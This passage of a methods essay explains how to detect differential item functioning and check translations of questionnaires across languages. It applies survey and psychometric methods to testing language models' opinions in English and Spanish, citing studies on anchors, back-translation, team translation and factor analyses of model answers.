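If adding β₂ improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF. If adding β₃ improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. When answers are scored right or wrong, the model has only one α. In the original example, β₂ is −1.10, which is −ln 3, and β₃ is zero. In the version where the groups' results are swapped in the high stratum, β₃ is 2.2 with a standard error of 0.8, so the regression detects the DIF that Mantel-Haenszel averaged away.

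Researchers measure the size of DIF by the increase in R², the share of variation in the answers that the regression explains, but they disagree about the cutoff. Gierl and colleagues propose treating increases below 0.035 as negligible, while *Translation and cultural validation of the University of Washington Caregiver Stress and Benefit Scales* used 0.02. The choice of cutoff can determine whether an item counts as having DIF. *Calibration and Validation of the Dutch-Flemish PROMIS Pain Interference Item Bank* compared Dutch-speaking and American patients and found uniform DIF in 2 of 40 items, with R² increases of 0.052 and 0.025. Only the first would count under the 0.035 cutoff. Together the two items changed the total score by less than half a point.

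The ordinal regression uses a single β₂, which moves all the thresholds by the same amount. If a Spanish label affects only the choice between 3 and 4, the regression shows this as a weaker shift across the whole scale. A researcher who suspects a particular label has to let the language effect differ by threshold.

The third detector, Lord's chi-square, compares item parameters instead of answers. The researcher fits an item response model separately in each language, puts the two sets of parameters on a common scale, and divides the squared differences by their uncertainty. For difficulty alone,

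χ² = (Spanish b − English b)² / (English SE² + Spanish SE²)

where SE is the standard error. With difficulties of 0 and 1.1 and standard errors of 0.3, χ² is 1.21/0.18 = 6.7, which is significant. The full test covers difficulty and discrimination together and allows for the correlation between their errors, so it can detect both kinds of DIF.

Lord's test matches respondents on the latent variable, which avoids the problems of the total score but makes the result depend on the item response model. Wallin and Huang describe a study of TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test, in which some items had asymmetric curves. Fitting the usual symmetric curve to such items can make DIF appear where there is none, and allowing asymmetry removed some of the DIF in the TIMSS data. Lord's test can also flag differences in parameters that hardly affect the answers. For example, an item might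 have a difficulty of −4 and a discrimination of 1 in English, and −5 and 0.8 in Spanish. With enough respondents the test would flag this item, even though the chances of a right answer in the two languages differ by less than four percentage points for anyone with an ability above −2.

Gierl and colleagues ran Mantel-Haenszel, logistic regression and a related method on the same English and French tests. The methods flagged similar but not identical sets of items, and the researchers recommend using two of the methods.

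### Why some items must be assumed fair

All of these detectors compare people who are equal on the latent variable, and researchers estimate who is equal from the answers to other items. If many of those items are also harder in Spanish, a Spanish speaker with a total score of 15 is more able than an English speaker with the same total. The researcher then underestimates the DIF in the biased items, and the fair items look too easy in Spanish. So the researcher has to use some items as anchors and assume that they work the same way in both languages.

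A wrong anchor can reverse the results. Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items, of which three are fair and two are easier in the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If a researcher mistakes the fifth item for a fair one and uses it as the only anchor, the results change as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Estimated ability of second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
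| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Correct |
| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 too high |

Now the three fair items appear to have DIF and the worst item appears fair. Both rows fit the data equally well. The data determine only how items have moved relative to each other, and the gap between items 1 and 5 is 0.8 in both rows. In 2015, Bechger and Maris used this fact to build a method that tests pairs of items. It can show that two items have moved apart between the groups, but not which one has changed.

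This makes the search circular. Researchers need fair items to find items with DIF, but the usual evidence that an item is fair is that it passed a DIF test. Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025), in *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments*, make this point about large testing programmes, which link their language versions through items that passed such a screening. Items can pass the screening even if all of them are harder in one language. Tests of language models have the same problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* takes its anchors from the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages, but a ranking does not change if all the items become harder together.

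Purification resembles the search for partial invariance. The researcher begins with all the items as anchors and keeps removing those with the most DIF until the set no longer changes. In the five-item example, the average shift is 0.28, so the fair items at first seem to have DIF of −0.28, and items 4 and 5 seem to have 0.32 and 0.52. Removing item 5 lowers the anchors' average shift to 0.15, and removing item 4 as well lowers it to 0, leaving the three fair items. But suppose the true shifts are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is then 0.48, so purification removes the two fair items, which are furthest from it, and ends with three biased anchors. Wallin and Huang note that convergence alone doesn't establish that the anchors are invariant.

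Penalised methods select the anchors and estimate the DIF in a single calculation. They look for the parameters that minimise

misfit + λ × (sum of the absolute DIF of all items)

The penalty pulls small DIF estimates to exactly zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. As *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023) explains, the items at zero then serve as anchors, so nobody has to choose them beforehand. In the original example, the correct solution has a total DIF of 1.4 and the one anchored on item 5 has 2.6, so the penalty favours the correct one. With shifts of 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the correct solution has a total of 2.4. Treating the last three items as fair lowers the total to 1.6, so the penalty favours the same wrong answer that purification gives.

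Like alignment, penalised methods assume that most items are fair. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls the problem "ill-posed" without some such assumption. When the same answers are used both to select the anchors and to test the remaining items, ordinary confidence intervals are also invalid, because they ignore the uncertainty in the selection. The method in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) provides valid intervals, but only if the true pattern of DIF is the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects.

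A wrong anchor item distorts comparisons most when the attitude scale is short. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, examined a four-item American authoritarianism scale that asks which qualities matter most in a child, such as obedience or independence. Black respondents score higher on it than white respondents. People who choose "respect for elders" may be expressing a norm about age rather than a preference for hierarchy, and obedience may be sensible to teach in a dangerous environment. When Zheng anchored the comparison on the items that seemed stable and let the others differ, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

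Researchers can also calculate the difference between groups with and without the suspect items. In *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, four of the nine items in a depression questionnaire had DIF between languages. The group that answered in Turkish was 1.03 standard deviations more depressed according to the five anchors and 1.04 according to all nine items, so the DIF barely changed the result. DIF mattered more in a study by Ong and Sireci, which Badham and colleagues review. Ong and Sireci gave the English and Malay versions of a mathematics test to the same bilingual pupils, half of whom took the English version first and half the Malay. They flagged 7 of the 40 items, and putting the two versions on one scale took an adjustment of 2 points with those items and 1 point without them. This is the human design closest to testing one language model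 in two languages. Because the same pupils take both versions, it can reveal a general difference in difficulty, provided they read both languages equally well.

### Anchoring vignettes

People who hold the same view can still use an answer scale differently, and if they do so on every item, no choice of anchor items will reveal it. In 2004, Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon proposed a remedy called anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people in specific situations. Respondents rated themselves and the people in the vignettes, which were the same for everyone. In one application, Chinese respondents claimed more influence on their government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's own ratings of the vignettes.

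For the income statement, the vignettes might describe Ana, who favours slightly higher taxes on top incomes and nothing more, and Luis, who wants a legal limit on earnings. The respondent rates how much Ana and Luis would each agree with the statement, then gives their own rating.

| | Ana | Own answer | Luis | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 4 | 5 | Between Ana and Luis |
| Spanish, different use of the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | Between Ana and Luis |
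| Spanish, less support | 3 | 3 | 5 | Level with Ana |

The researcher uses the position in place of the rating. With two vignettes there are five possible positions, from below Ana to above Luis. If a respondent gives Ana and Luis the same rating or puts them in the wrong order, the answer may fit several positions, and in that case the researcher can only record a range.

The method rests on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. A language model might violate it by answering cautiously about its own opinions and freely about fictional people. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents understand Ana's views in the same way, and likewise Luis's. This requires an accurate translation of the vignettes. An overly strong translation of the income statement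 itself does less harm, because it tends to lower all three ratings together.

### What causes DIF in translated tests

*Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) is the best-known study of why translated items show DIF. It used the entrance test for Israeli universities, which had been translated from Hebrew into Russian, and found DIF in 34 percent of the verbal items. DIF appeared in 65 percent of the analogies, where it mostly favoured the Russian speakers, and in 45 percent of the sentence completions. A panel of translators concluded that the main causes were differences in word difficulty, changes in an item's format or content, and differences in cultural relevance.

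Short items seem most prone to DIF. In *translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests*, an interview by the translation company cApStAn, Allalouf explains that a multiple-choice analogy can consist of only ten words, so a difference in the difficulty of any of them causes DIF. Reading passages translate better because they contain much more text. Sentence completions often require a different sentence structure in the new language. Attitude statements are also short, so this finding is a reason for caution with political and moral questionnaires, although the study did not include any.

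If the panel had found the true causes of the DIF, correcting them should reduce it. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018) tested this. A panel revised 37 of the flagged items and gave them to new test takers. DIF fell in 27 items, significantly in 12 of them, and rose in eight, significantly in two. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because items selected for their high DIF tend to have less when measured again. Still, 12 significant decreases against two significant increases suggest that the panel was often right about the causes.

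Other reviewers have been less successful. Gierl and colleagues compared English- and French-speaking pupils on a sixth-grade achievement test in Canada and flagged 7 items in mathematics and 26 in social studies. Three reviewers compared the English questions with back-translations of the French ones. They found translation differences in two of the flagged mathematics items and six of the social studies items, which leaves the DIF in 25 of the 33 items unexplained. Some translation errors are obvious. In an example the researchers take from Ronald Hambleton, an English question asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live, and the Swedish version gave away the answer by translating "webbed feet" as "swimming feet".

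Large international tests show the extent of DIF across many languages. Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur, in *Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of the PIRLS and PISA*, analysed two reading tests, PISA 2000 for 15-year-olds and PIRLS 2001 for fourth-graders. They estimated each item's difficulty in each national version and compared it with the international value.

| | PISA 2000 | PIRLS 2001 |
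|---|---|---|
| Items | 121 | 96 |
| National versions | 47 | 43 |
| Variance in difficulty shared across versions | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| Average absolute DIF | 0.334 logits | 0.388 logits |

A third of a logit changes a 50 percent chance of a right answer to about 58 percent. On the ETS scale it is roughly 0.8, so the average DIF is negligible, and some of it is sampling error. However, there are large differences between versions. Agreement was lower for languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Arabic and Japanese, and for poorer countries. Countries that used the same language version usually agreed more closely. But the lowest agreement in PIRLS, 50 percent, was in Belize, where translation can't be the reason because pupils took the test in English.

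Language and country are hard to separate in such data. Grisay, de Jong and colleagues (2007), in *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries*, grouped 70 national versions of a science test by the pattern of their item difficulties. Most versions in the same language grouped together, as did languages within the Germanic, Romance and Slavic families. But the Finnish version was closest to the German and Scandinavian ones, although Finnish is unrelated to those languages, and Israel's Hebrew and Arabic versions formed their own group. Badham and colleagues describe a study by Gökçe and colleagues that compared the two influences directly in TIMSS mathematics. DIF was smallest between countries that shared a language, larger between languages within one country, and largest when both differed. This suggests language contributes more to DIF than country does, at least in mathematics.

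Some of this DIF arises even when the translation is accurate. In *Language effects in international testing*, El Masri, Baird and Graesser compared PISA science questions in English, French and Arabic. One of their examples is "crescent moon". "Crescent" is a rare word in English, but the French equivalent is also the name of a pastry and the Arabic one names a symbol of Islam, so an accurate translation is easier to read than the original. McGrane and colleagues found that measures of linguistic complexity explained at most 11 percent of the variation in DIF in science exams for the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma taken in many countries.

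## Translating the questions: back-translation, team translation and their checks

DIF tests find a badly translated item only after many respondents have answered it, and they can miss an error that affects every item, such as a mistranslated answer option. Survey researchers therefore try to catch translation errors before anyone takes the questionnaire. For decades they usually used back-translation, in which a second translator translates the questionnaire back into the original language and the researcher compares the result with the original.

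### Brislin's procedure

The psychologist Richard Brislin made back-translation popular with a 1970 article about experiments on the island of Guam, which Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes in detail. For a questionnaire going from English to Spanish, Brislin's procedure would be:

1. Write the English in short, simple sentences, without metaphors, passives or hypotheticals.
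2. Find competent translators who know the subject.
3. Have one translator write the Spanish version, and another, who has not seen the original, translate it back into English.
4. Have raters compare the two English versions and mark differences in meaning. If they find any, repeat step 3, changing the original English where necessary.
5. Try the Spanish version on Spanish speakers, and ask a bilingual person to examine it critically.
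6. Give the questionnaire to bilingual people, some in English, some in Spanish and some half in each, and compare their answers.
7. Report how well the different checks agreed.

*Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) describes the basic form of the method, which keeps only steps 3 and 4. It is appealing because the researcher doesn't need to read Spanish. It also catches plain mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the word "campaigning" in an English question that mentioned charities came back from German as "election campaigning" because the translator had written *Wahlkampf*.

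Brislin's own results were mixed. He had 94 students translate short essays between English and the languages of the region. For some of the essays, one group of raters counted errors by comparing the original English with the back-translation, while bilingual raters counted errors in the translations. The two counts correlated at 0.58, sharing only about a third of their variation. One set of essays in Palauan had the fewest errors according to the bilingual raters but a very poor back-translation. Trying the material on native speakers also revealed errors that comparing the English versions had missed.

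For step 6, Brislin used a 33-item questionnaire on people's wish to look good to others. Translating it into Chamorro, the main local language, took six translators, three rounds and more than 200 hours. Twenty bilingual students then answered "true" to an average of 14.45 items in English, and twenty others to 14.20 in Chamorro. Brislin saw the similar averages as a sign of a good translation. But the standard deviation was about 5 in each group, so the standard error of the difference was about 1.6, and a true difference of three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

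The same design, with a few hundred people per version, would be valuable for testing a language model. If bilingual people answer both versions alike and the model does not, the translation is unlikely to explain the difference in the model's answers.

### Why a perfect return proves little

Brislin knew that two identical English versions can hide a bad translation. Both translators may share a habit of pairing words that aren't equivalent, such as "friend" and "amigo". A skilled back-translator may work out what a poor translation was supposed to say. And a translation that copies English grammar is easy to turn back into English, however odd it sounds to Spanish speakers. The statement about income differences could go wrong in all of these ways (the translations are invented):

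| Spanish version | Back-translation | Comparison with the original | Quality of the Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Estado debería reducir las diferencias de riqueza | The state should reduce wealth differences | Error found | Wrong, since wealth is not income |
| El Estado debe reducir las diferencias de ingresos | The state should reduce income differences | No error found | Too strong, since "debe" is closer to "must" |
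| El Estado debería reducir los ingresos diferentes | The state should reduce income differences | No error found | Wrong ("reduce the different incomes") |
| El Estado debería reducir ingreso diferencias | The state should reduce income differences | No error found | Ungrammatical, with English word order |
| El Estado debería disminuir las diferencias de ingresos | The state ought to lessen income gaps | Error suspected | Good |

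In every row, "el Estado" is back-translated as "the state", so the comparison doesn't show that the English word is ambiguous to Americans. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, adds that the difference between a formal and an informal "you" is lost in back-translation into English. Literal translations also tend to match the original when back-translated, although they often cause DIF.

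Real surveys contain similar cases. Behr and Hanke mention a German translation of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" that used *depressiv*, a word that suggests an illness more than a mood. The back-translation, "I've felt low and depressed", looked harmless. They also describe a false alarm, in which "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation".

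The examples come from *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017), which re-examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When Behr asked additional people to compare the same back-translations with the originals, they did not consistently flag the same problems. She also had native speakers check the translations directly. These checks showed that back-translation had raised quite a number of false alarms and, more seriously, had missed many of the problems.

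Researchers in Germany later ran an experiment that started with English–German translations containing 29 known problems. A simple back-translation procedure left 22 of them in the German text, while discussion by a team of translators and survey experts removed them all. The researchers then tested both final versions of 15 items in a web survey. The average answers differed significantly between versions for five items, but only one of these differences was clearly due to an error that back-translation had left in.

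Many translation errors therefore barely affect average answers, at least among people, so similar averages don't show that two translations mean the same thing. One item in the survey said that Germany should limit immigration to protect "our national way of life", which one version translated as *Kultur* (culture) and the other as *Lebensweise* (way of living). The averages did not differ significantly, but when the researchers asked respondents what they had been thinking of, those who read *Kultur* mentioned language and fundamental values more often.

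Coulthard, a translator himself, concludes that expert translators make back-translation unnecessary. In one of his trials, two experts translated a health questionnaire, and a back-translation of their draft revealed no problem that they hadn't already discussed. In his second trial, the result was poor because one of the translators was not skilled enough. He takes this as further proof that expertise is what matters, but it also shows why researchers who can't judge a translator's work want some check on it. Back-translation is a reasonable first filter for gross errors in languages that nobody on the project reads, but passing it is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent.

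### Team translation

The main alternative to back-translation is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Survey methodologists developed it for the European Social Survey, and *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* (Zavala-Rojas, Behr and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "gold standard" of survey translation. Two people first translate the questionnaire independently, or divide it between them. At least one should be a professional translator or a linguist, and the other may be a social scientist. They then go through the text with a reviewer, and an adjudicator, who is often the reviewer, makes the final decisions. The team tries out the questionnaire before the survey begins, and records difficult choices and unresolved problems.

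Unlike in back-translation, the team judges the Spanish text itself. If one translator has written "debe" and the other "debería", they have to discuss how strong "should" is in the original. To do this, they need to know what the question is meant to ask, so source questionnaires often include notes for translators. One note explains that "neighbourhood" means the part of the town or city where the respondent lives. In the German web survey, 8 percent of those who read *Nachbarschaft* thought of their neighbours instead, while nobody who read *Wohngegend* (residential area) did.

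Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend team translation in their widely used guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, and say that back-translation no longer meets the standard. In its guidelines for translating and adapting tests, the International Test Commission, an association of test publishers and researchers, says translators should know both cultures and the subject of the test as well as the languages. It also says test developers should run a pilot study and provide statistical evidence that the versions are equivalent. Factor models and DIF tests can provide this evidence.

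The World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and morality, translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of a country's population speak as their first language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) explains that a country that has taken part before keeps its earlier translation of any repeated question. This protects comparisons over time, because a change of wording can't be mistaken for a change of opinion. It doesn't improve comparisons between languages, because any old mistranslation is kept too.

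Most of TRAPD works the same way when the respondent is a language model. A machine can write one of the two drafts, and the records should also cover the prompt, the answer options and the exact version of any translation system. Pretesting, however, still needs people. In a method Brislin describes, interviewers pick respondents and questions at random and ask "What do you mean?" after an answer. A model can explain in fluent Spanish how it understood "el Estado", and its explanation may help a researcher interpret its rating. But if the model takes the term to mean a regional government, the explanation alone doesn't show whether the translation is ambiguous or the model misread a clear sentence. To find out, the researcher has to ask Spanish speakers how they read it.

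### Changing the original, and items with no equivalent

When a translator can't match the original wording, it is sometimes easier to change the original. This is called decentering, because the English text is no longer the fixed centre that all other versions must match. For example, a researcher could replace "the state" with "the national government" and "el Estado" with "el gobierno nacional", which leaves less room for different readings in either language.

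Decentering changes the English question, so in surveys of people the new answers can no longer be compared with those from earlier years. A language model can answer the revised English questions within minutes, so the researcher loses only the comparison with published results from people or other models.

Some items have no equivalent in the other culture, or only a misleading one. Coulthard retells an example from the 1960s in which a German and an American mother both say how they would punish "misbehaviour". The German mother may be thinking of a child who is ten minutes late for dinner, and the American mother of one who doesn't come home for dinner at all. More specific wording solves this problem. For harder cases, the political scientists Przeworski and Teune suggested a core of items that make sense everywhere, plus separate items for each culture. Only the core items could be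 compared directly. Prince and Mombour, who worked with bilingual respondents, advised dropping any item that still drew different answers after repeated translation attempts. For a language model, this rule would remove the very items that the model judges differently in the two languages.

*Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* gives guidelines for translating health questionnaires that cover four kinds of equivalence: semantic, idiomatic, experiential and conceptual. Experiential equivalence goes beyond matching words, since it means that people in the target culture actually encounter the situation in the question. To achieve it, a translator may replace a foreign sport or institution with a local one.

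This kind of replacement can be a mistake in a test of a model's beliefs. In the United States, "Social Security should be more generous" is mainly a statement about pensions. In Spain, the *Seguridad Social* also covers sick pay, and people often use the name for public health care. A literal translation would therefore change the meaning, even though back-translation would return the original English wording. A survey of people in Spain might ask about Spanish pensions instead, because respondents can't be expected to have views on the American system. But a model may be well informed about the American system in both languages. If the aim is to test whether it holds the same belief in English and Spanish, both versions should name the American scheme. The version about Spanish pensions is better for testing how the model answers users' questions about their own country.

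### Machine translation of survey questions

Until recently, guidelines discouraged machine translation of questionnaires. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues tested it on 40 questions from the European Social Survey and the European Values Study, split into 268 segments. Three teams translated them into German and three into Russian. In each language, one team worked from two human translations. The other two teams each worked from one human translation and one machine translation, which a social scientist had corrected thoroughly for one team and lightly for the other. After the team discussions, the final texts contained almost the same number of errors, and only the German team with the lightly corrected version did slightly worse.

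The result supports using machine translation within a team, but provides little evidence about using it alone, because every team had a human translation to compare with and people to review the text. Each combination of method and language also had only one team, so a particularly careful team's work could have hidden a weakness in its method.

In *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026) had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translate the same English questionnaire into German, either from scratch or by correcting a machine translation. About 250 people answered each of the 32 versions. The average answers to an item varied between versions, sometimes substantially. Corrected machine translations gave results closer to those of the official German version and to one another. However,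 machine errors that translators failed to notice produced systematic bias, and both professionals and social scientists missed some of these errors.

These findings matter for anyone who tests a model with a single translation, because part of the gap between languages may belong to that particular wording. In the opening example, the gap was 0.4, and a hundred runs in each language gave a standard error of 0.10. Suppose that equally good Spanish translations would give average ratings with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the English statement is fixed and there is only one Spanish version, the standard error of the gap becomes

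√(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.22

The gap is now less than two standard errors from zero. More runs would not help much, since they reduce only the first term. More translations would. If the researcher divides the hundred Spanish runs among eight independent translations, the standard error is

√(0.10² + 0.20²/8) = 0.12

Producing eight translated versions of a questionnaire is usually too expensive for human surveys, but machine translation makes it cheap. A researcher can therefore vary the translation and measure how much the answers change.

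Machine translations may not be independent. If the effects of the eight wordings correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, and it would stay above 0.17 even with unlimited versions. The smaller spread that Tsai and colleagues found among corrected machine translations is concerning because versions that started from the same machine output can agree and all be wrong. It is safer to combine different translation systems with at least one version that a person wrote from scratch.

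### A model that translates its own test

Back-translation is a weak check when the model under test does the translating. If the model treats "should" and "debe" as equivalents, it will write "debe" in the Spanish version and turn it back into "should" when asked to check, so the check will miss any difference in meaning. The same problem arose with "friend" and "amigo", but here one model translates in both directions, so both translations are certain to reflect the same habits. The model may also recognise a famous questionnaire and reproduce the English from memory, in which case the check doesn't depend on the Spanish text at all.

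A model that translates its own test questions could also look more consistent than it is. It is likely to choose Spanish words that it associates closely with the English ones, which would lead it to answer both versions similarly. A Spanish-speaking user may phrase the same question in a way that the model interprets differently.

A separate system should therefore do the back-translation, without seeing the original. This is only a partial safeguard. Systems from different developers learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes about which words are equivalent, so someone who speaks both languages still has to read the Spanish translation.

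Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, followed part of this advice. They used a language model to translate survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish because human translations did not exist for all of them. They acknowledged that the translations might contain errors or lose nuances, and the native speakers among them checked the translations.

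### What multilingual model studies usually do

Researchers who test models in many languages tend to use commercial machine translation and check a sample of the output. For *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) translated 777 psychological questions into seven languages with Microsoft's Azure service, and two researchers cross-checked a sample. Checking a sample gives an idea of the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. If 39 of the questions in one language (5 percent) were mistranslated, a random sample of 50 would turn up two or three of them, and the other 36 or so would stay in the test.

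Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, used Google Translate and DeepL for nine languages. They checked a random part of the output for correctness, though not necessarily for fluency, and found that Google Translate had turned the answer option "a little agree" into Korean for "hardly agree". They corrected it, but if their sample had missed it, the error could have distorted the answers to every item that used the scale. An error in the instructions or answer options does far more harm than one in a single item, and both are short enough to check in full.

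Liu and colleagues avoided machine-translating the questions by using the official World Values Survey questionnaires. They had GPT-4 translate the instructions and checked the translations by hand. GPT-4 was also one of the models they tested, so it answered under instructions it had translated itself. Official translations are a better starting point than unchecked machine output, but they need checking too, given the ten flagged statements in the official Spanish version of the Political Compass.

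## Who the respondents are when a language model is tested

Factor models and DIF tests need many respondents who differ from one another, and a single language model doesn't provide them. In the straight-line factor model, if the errors are independent, the covariance of two items is

loading of item 1 × loading of item 2 × variance of the latent variable

If all respondents support redistribution to the same degree, the variance in support is zero, so the items don't correlate, whatever their loadings. Collecting more answers doesn't change this.

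Suppose a researcher gives one model five statements about redistribution, each in a new conversation, and repeats this a hundred times. The answers to each statement may vary, but the seventh answer to the first statement is independent of the seventh answer to the second, so the expected covariance between the two statements is zero. Often the answers hardly vary. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are). Most items got the same answer every time, which ruled out a factor analysis.

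A hundred runs of one model are enough to compare its average answers in English and Spanish. But to find out whether the items measure the same thing in both languages, researchers need a substitute for a sample of people.

### Many models, many runs or many personas

Researchers have tried three substitutes, and each supports a different claim.

| Respondents | What varies | What an invariance test between languages could show |
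|---|---|---|
| Many models | Training and design | Whether the questionnaire compares models in the same way in both languages |
| Many runs of one model | Random choices while the model writes | Whether that model's answers fit together in the same way in both languages |
| One model playing many personas | Descriptions in the prompt | Whether the model portrays the same people alike in both languages |

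Testing a set of models is the closest match to surveying people. In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues mention more than 4,500 models on one public leaderboard. But many models are variants of the same few base models, and even competing developers train on much of the same text, so fifty models provide less information than fifty unrelated people. The results also describe differences between models, which may not match how any one model behaves. Similarly, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. A questionnaire could pass an invariance test across fifty models even if one of them misread "el Estado", because the test would treat that model's odd answers as error.

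Answers to different questions can correlate across runs of one model if each run puts the whole questionnaire in one conversation, where earlier answers influence later ones. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, runs the questionnaire this way and treats each conversation as a respondent, on the theory that a model contains many possible speakers and each conversation samples one. A simpler explanation for the correlations is that a model that has already written a 5 for "The state should reduce income differences" may give the reversed statement a 1 just to stay consistent. If a belief is a disposition that is stable across runs, differences between runs are noise around that belief rather than different beliefs. The same objection applies to counting one model under several sampling settings as several respondents.

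Personas let the researcher create as much variation as needed, but the answers then concern imaginary people. A model whose own answers lean against redistribution can still answer convincingly as a trade unionist. Personas do help with comparing languages, because the researcher can put the same description into both versions, and the persona's view should then be the same in each, as with Ana and Luis in the anchoring vignettes. This works only if the description states the view. Given just "a 45-year-old nurse", the model has to fill in the rest, and may answer as an American nurse in English and a Spanish one in Spanish.

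Demographic details also seem to produce little of the variation found between real people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared two models' simulated answers with the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The simulations reproduced country averages moderately well but individual differences hardly at all. The mean of neighbouring countries' survey results matched a country's average better than the simulations did.

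Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treat each of 17 models as an individual. They leave out factor analysis because it is unclear how to construct a sample of models. Instead, they count how often a model's answers stay the same when they reword the items or reverse the answer options. This is a reasonable way to study one model's consistency, but it doesn't estimate loadings or intercepts.

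### Factor analyses of models' answers

Personality questionnaires usually find five broad traits in people, including extraversion and conscientiousness. Sühr and colleagues tested whether the same structure appears when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each play 100 personas and answer a 60-item questionnaire. In people, the items for each trait cluster together, and reversed items have loadings of the opposite sign. None of the language models reproduced the clusters, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reversed items. A factor model with three facets per trait came close to an acceptable fit for people, with a CFI of 0.90, but its CFI was at most 0.61 for the language models. No factor model fitted the language models' answers acceptably, so the researchers could not run a multigroup test.

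The questionnaire still looked reliable by the usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the items of a scale correlate more strongly. Alpha was 0.94 for Llama 2 in one setting and 0.87 for people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes one way this can happen, called "factorial collapse". If training makes a model agreeable, it endorses nearly every desirable statement, and separate traits merge into one general factor. A high alpha in both English and Spanish is therefore poor evidence that a scale measures its intended attitude in either language.

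The results may exaggerate how badly the human structure fits. A hundred personas is a small sample for 60 items, which tends to worsen the fit. The personas also may not have varied much on the traits, since a description such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily" gives little information about how extraverted someone is. The models date from 2023.

Questionnaires written for humans might also cover the wrong topics for language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour that is known to differ between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of 240 of the items gave five factors, which Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Runs of the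 same model aren't independent, so Contreras weighted them to count each model once, for an effective sample of 25.

The five factors looked almost the same in the first 15 runs and the last 15. Tucker's congruence, which compares two sets of loadings and equals 1 when they are proportional, was at least 0.957 for every factor. But the comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.528 for a confirmatory model that assigned each item to one factor, and 0.646 for a looser model in which items could load on several. Contreras considers poor fit typical of broad questionnaires and relies on the congruence instead.

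However, both halves contain the same 25 models, whose scores barely changed from run to run. The high congruence shows that 15 runs are enough, but not that another 25 models would produce the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. Most factors stayed similar, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. With so few models and so many items, a confirmatory model was very unlikely to fit well, and the same would be true of a configural model for English and Spanish.

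Contreras also compared the models' questionnaire scores with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities. The average correlation was 0.09, so even stable factors may reflect only the models' descriptions of themselves and not their behaviour.

Questionnaires on different topics may largely measure the same difference between models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotions, values and well-being, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single component explained 47.1 percent of the variance in these scores, and the next explained 12.0 percent. Models at one end of the first component endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations more readily, and statements that make a person look good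 less readily. When told to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on some items. A score based on those items correlated with the first component at 0.86.

The 47.1 percent figure applies to the 45 summary scores, not to answers to single items. Each score tracks the main direction in which the models' answers to one questionnaire differ, so a general answering tendency could easily dominate many of the scores. The same risk applies to any invariance test that uses many models as respondents. If a scale about redistribution mostly measured how willing each model was to express opinions, and that willingness was the same in English and Spanish, the scale could pass the test without measuring support for redistribution.

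### Comparing the correlations directly

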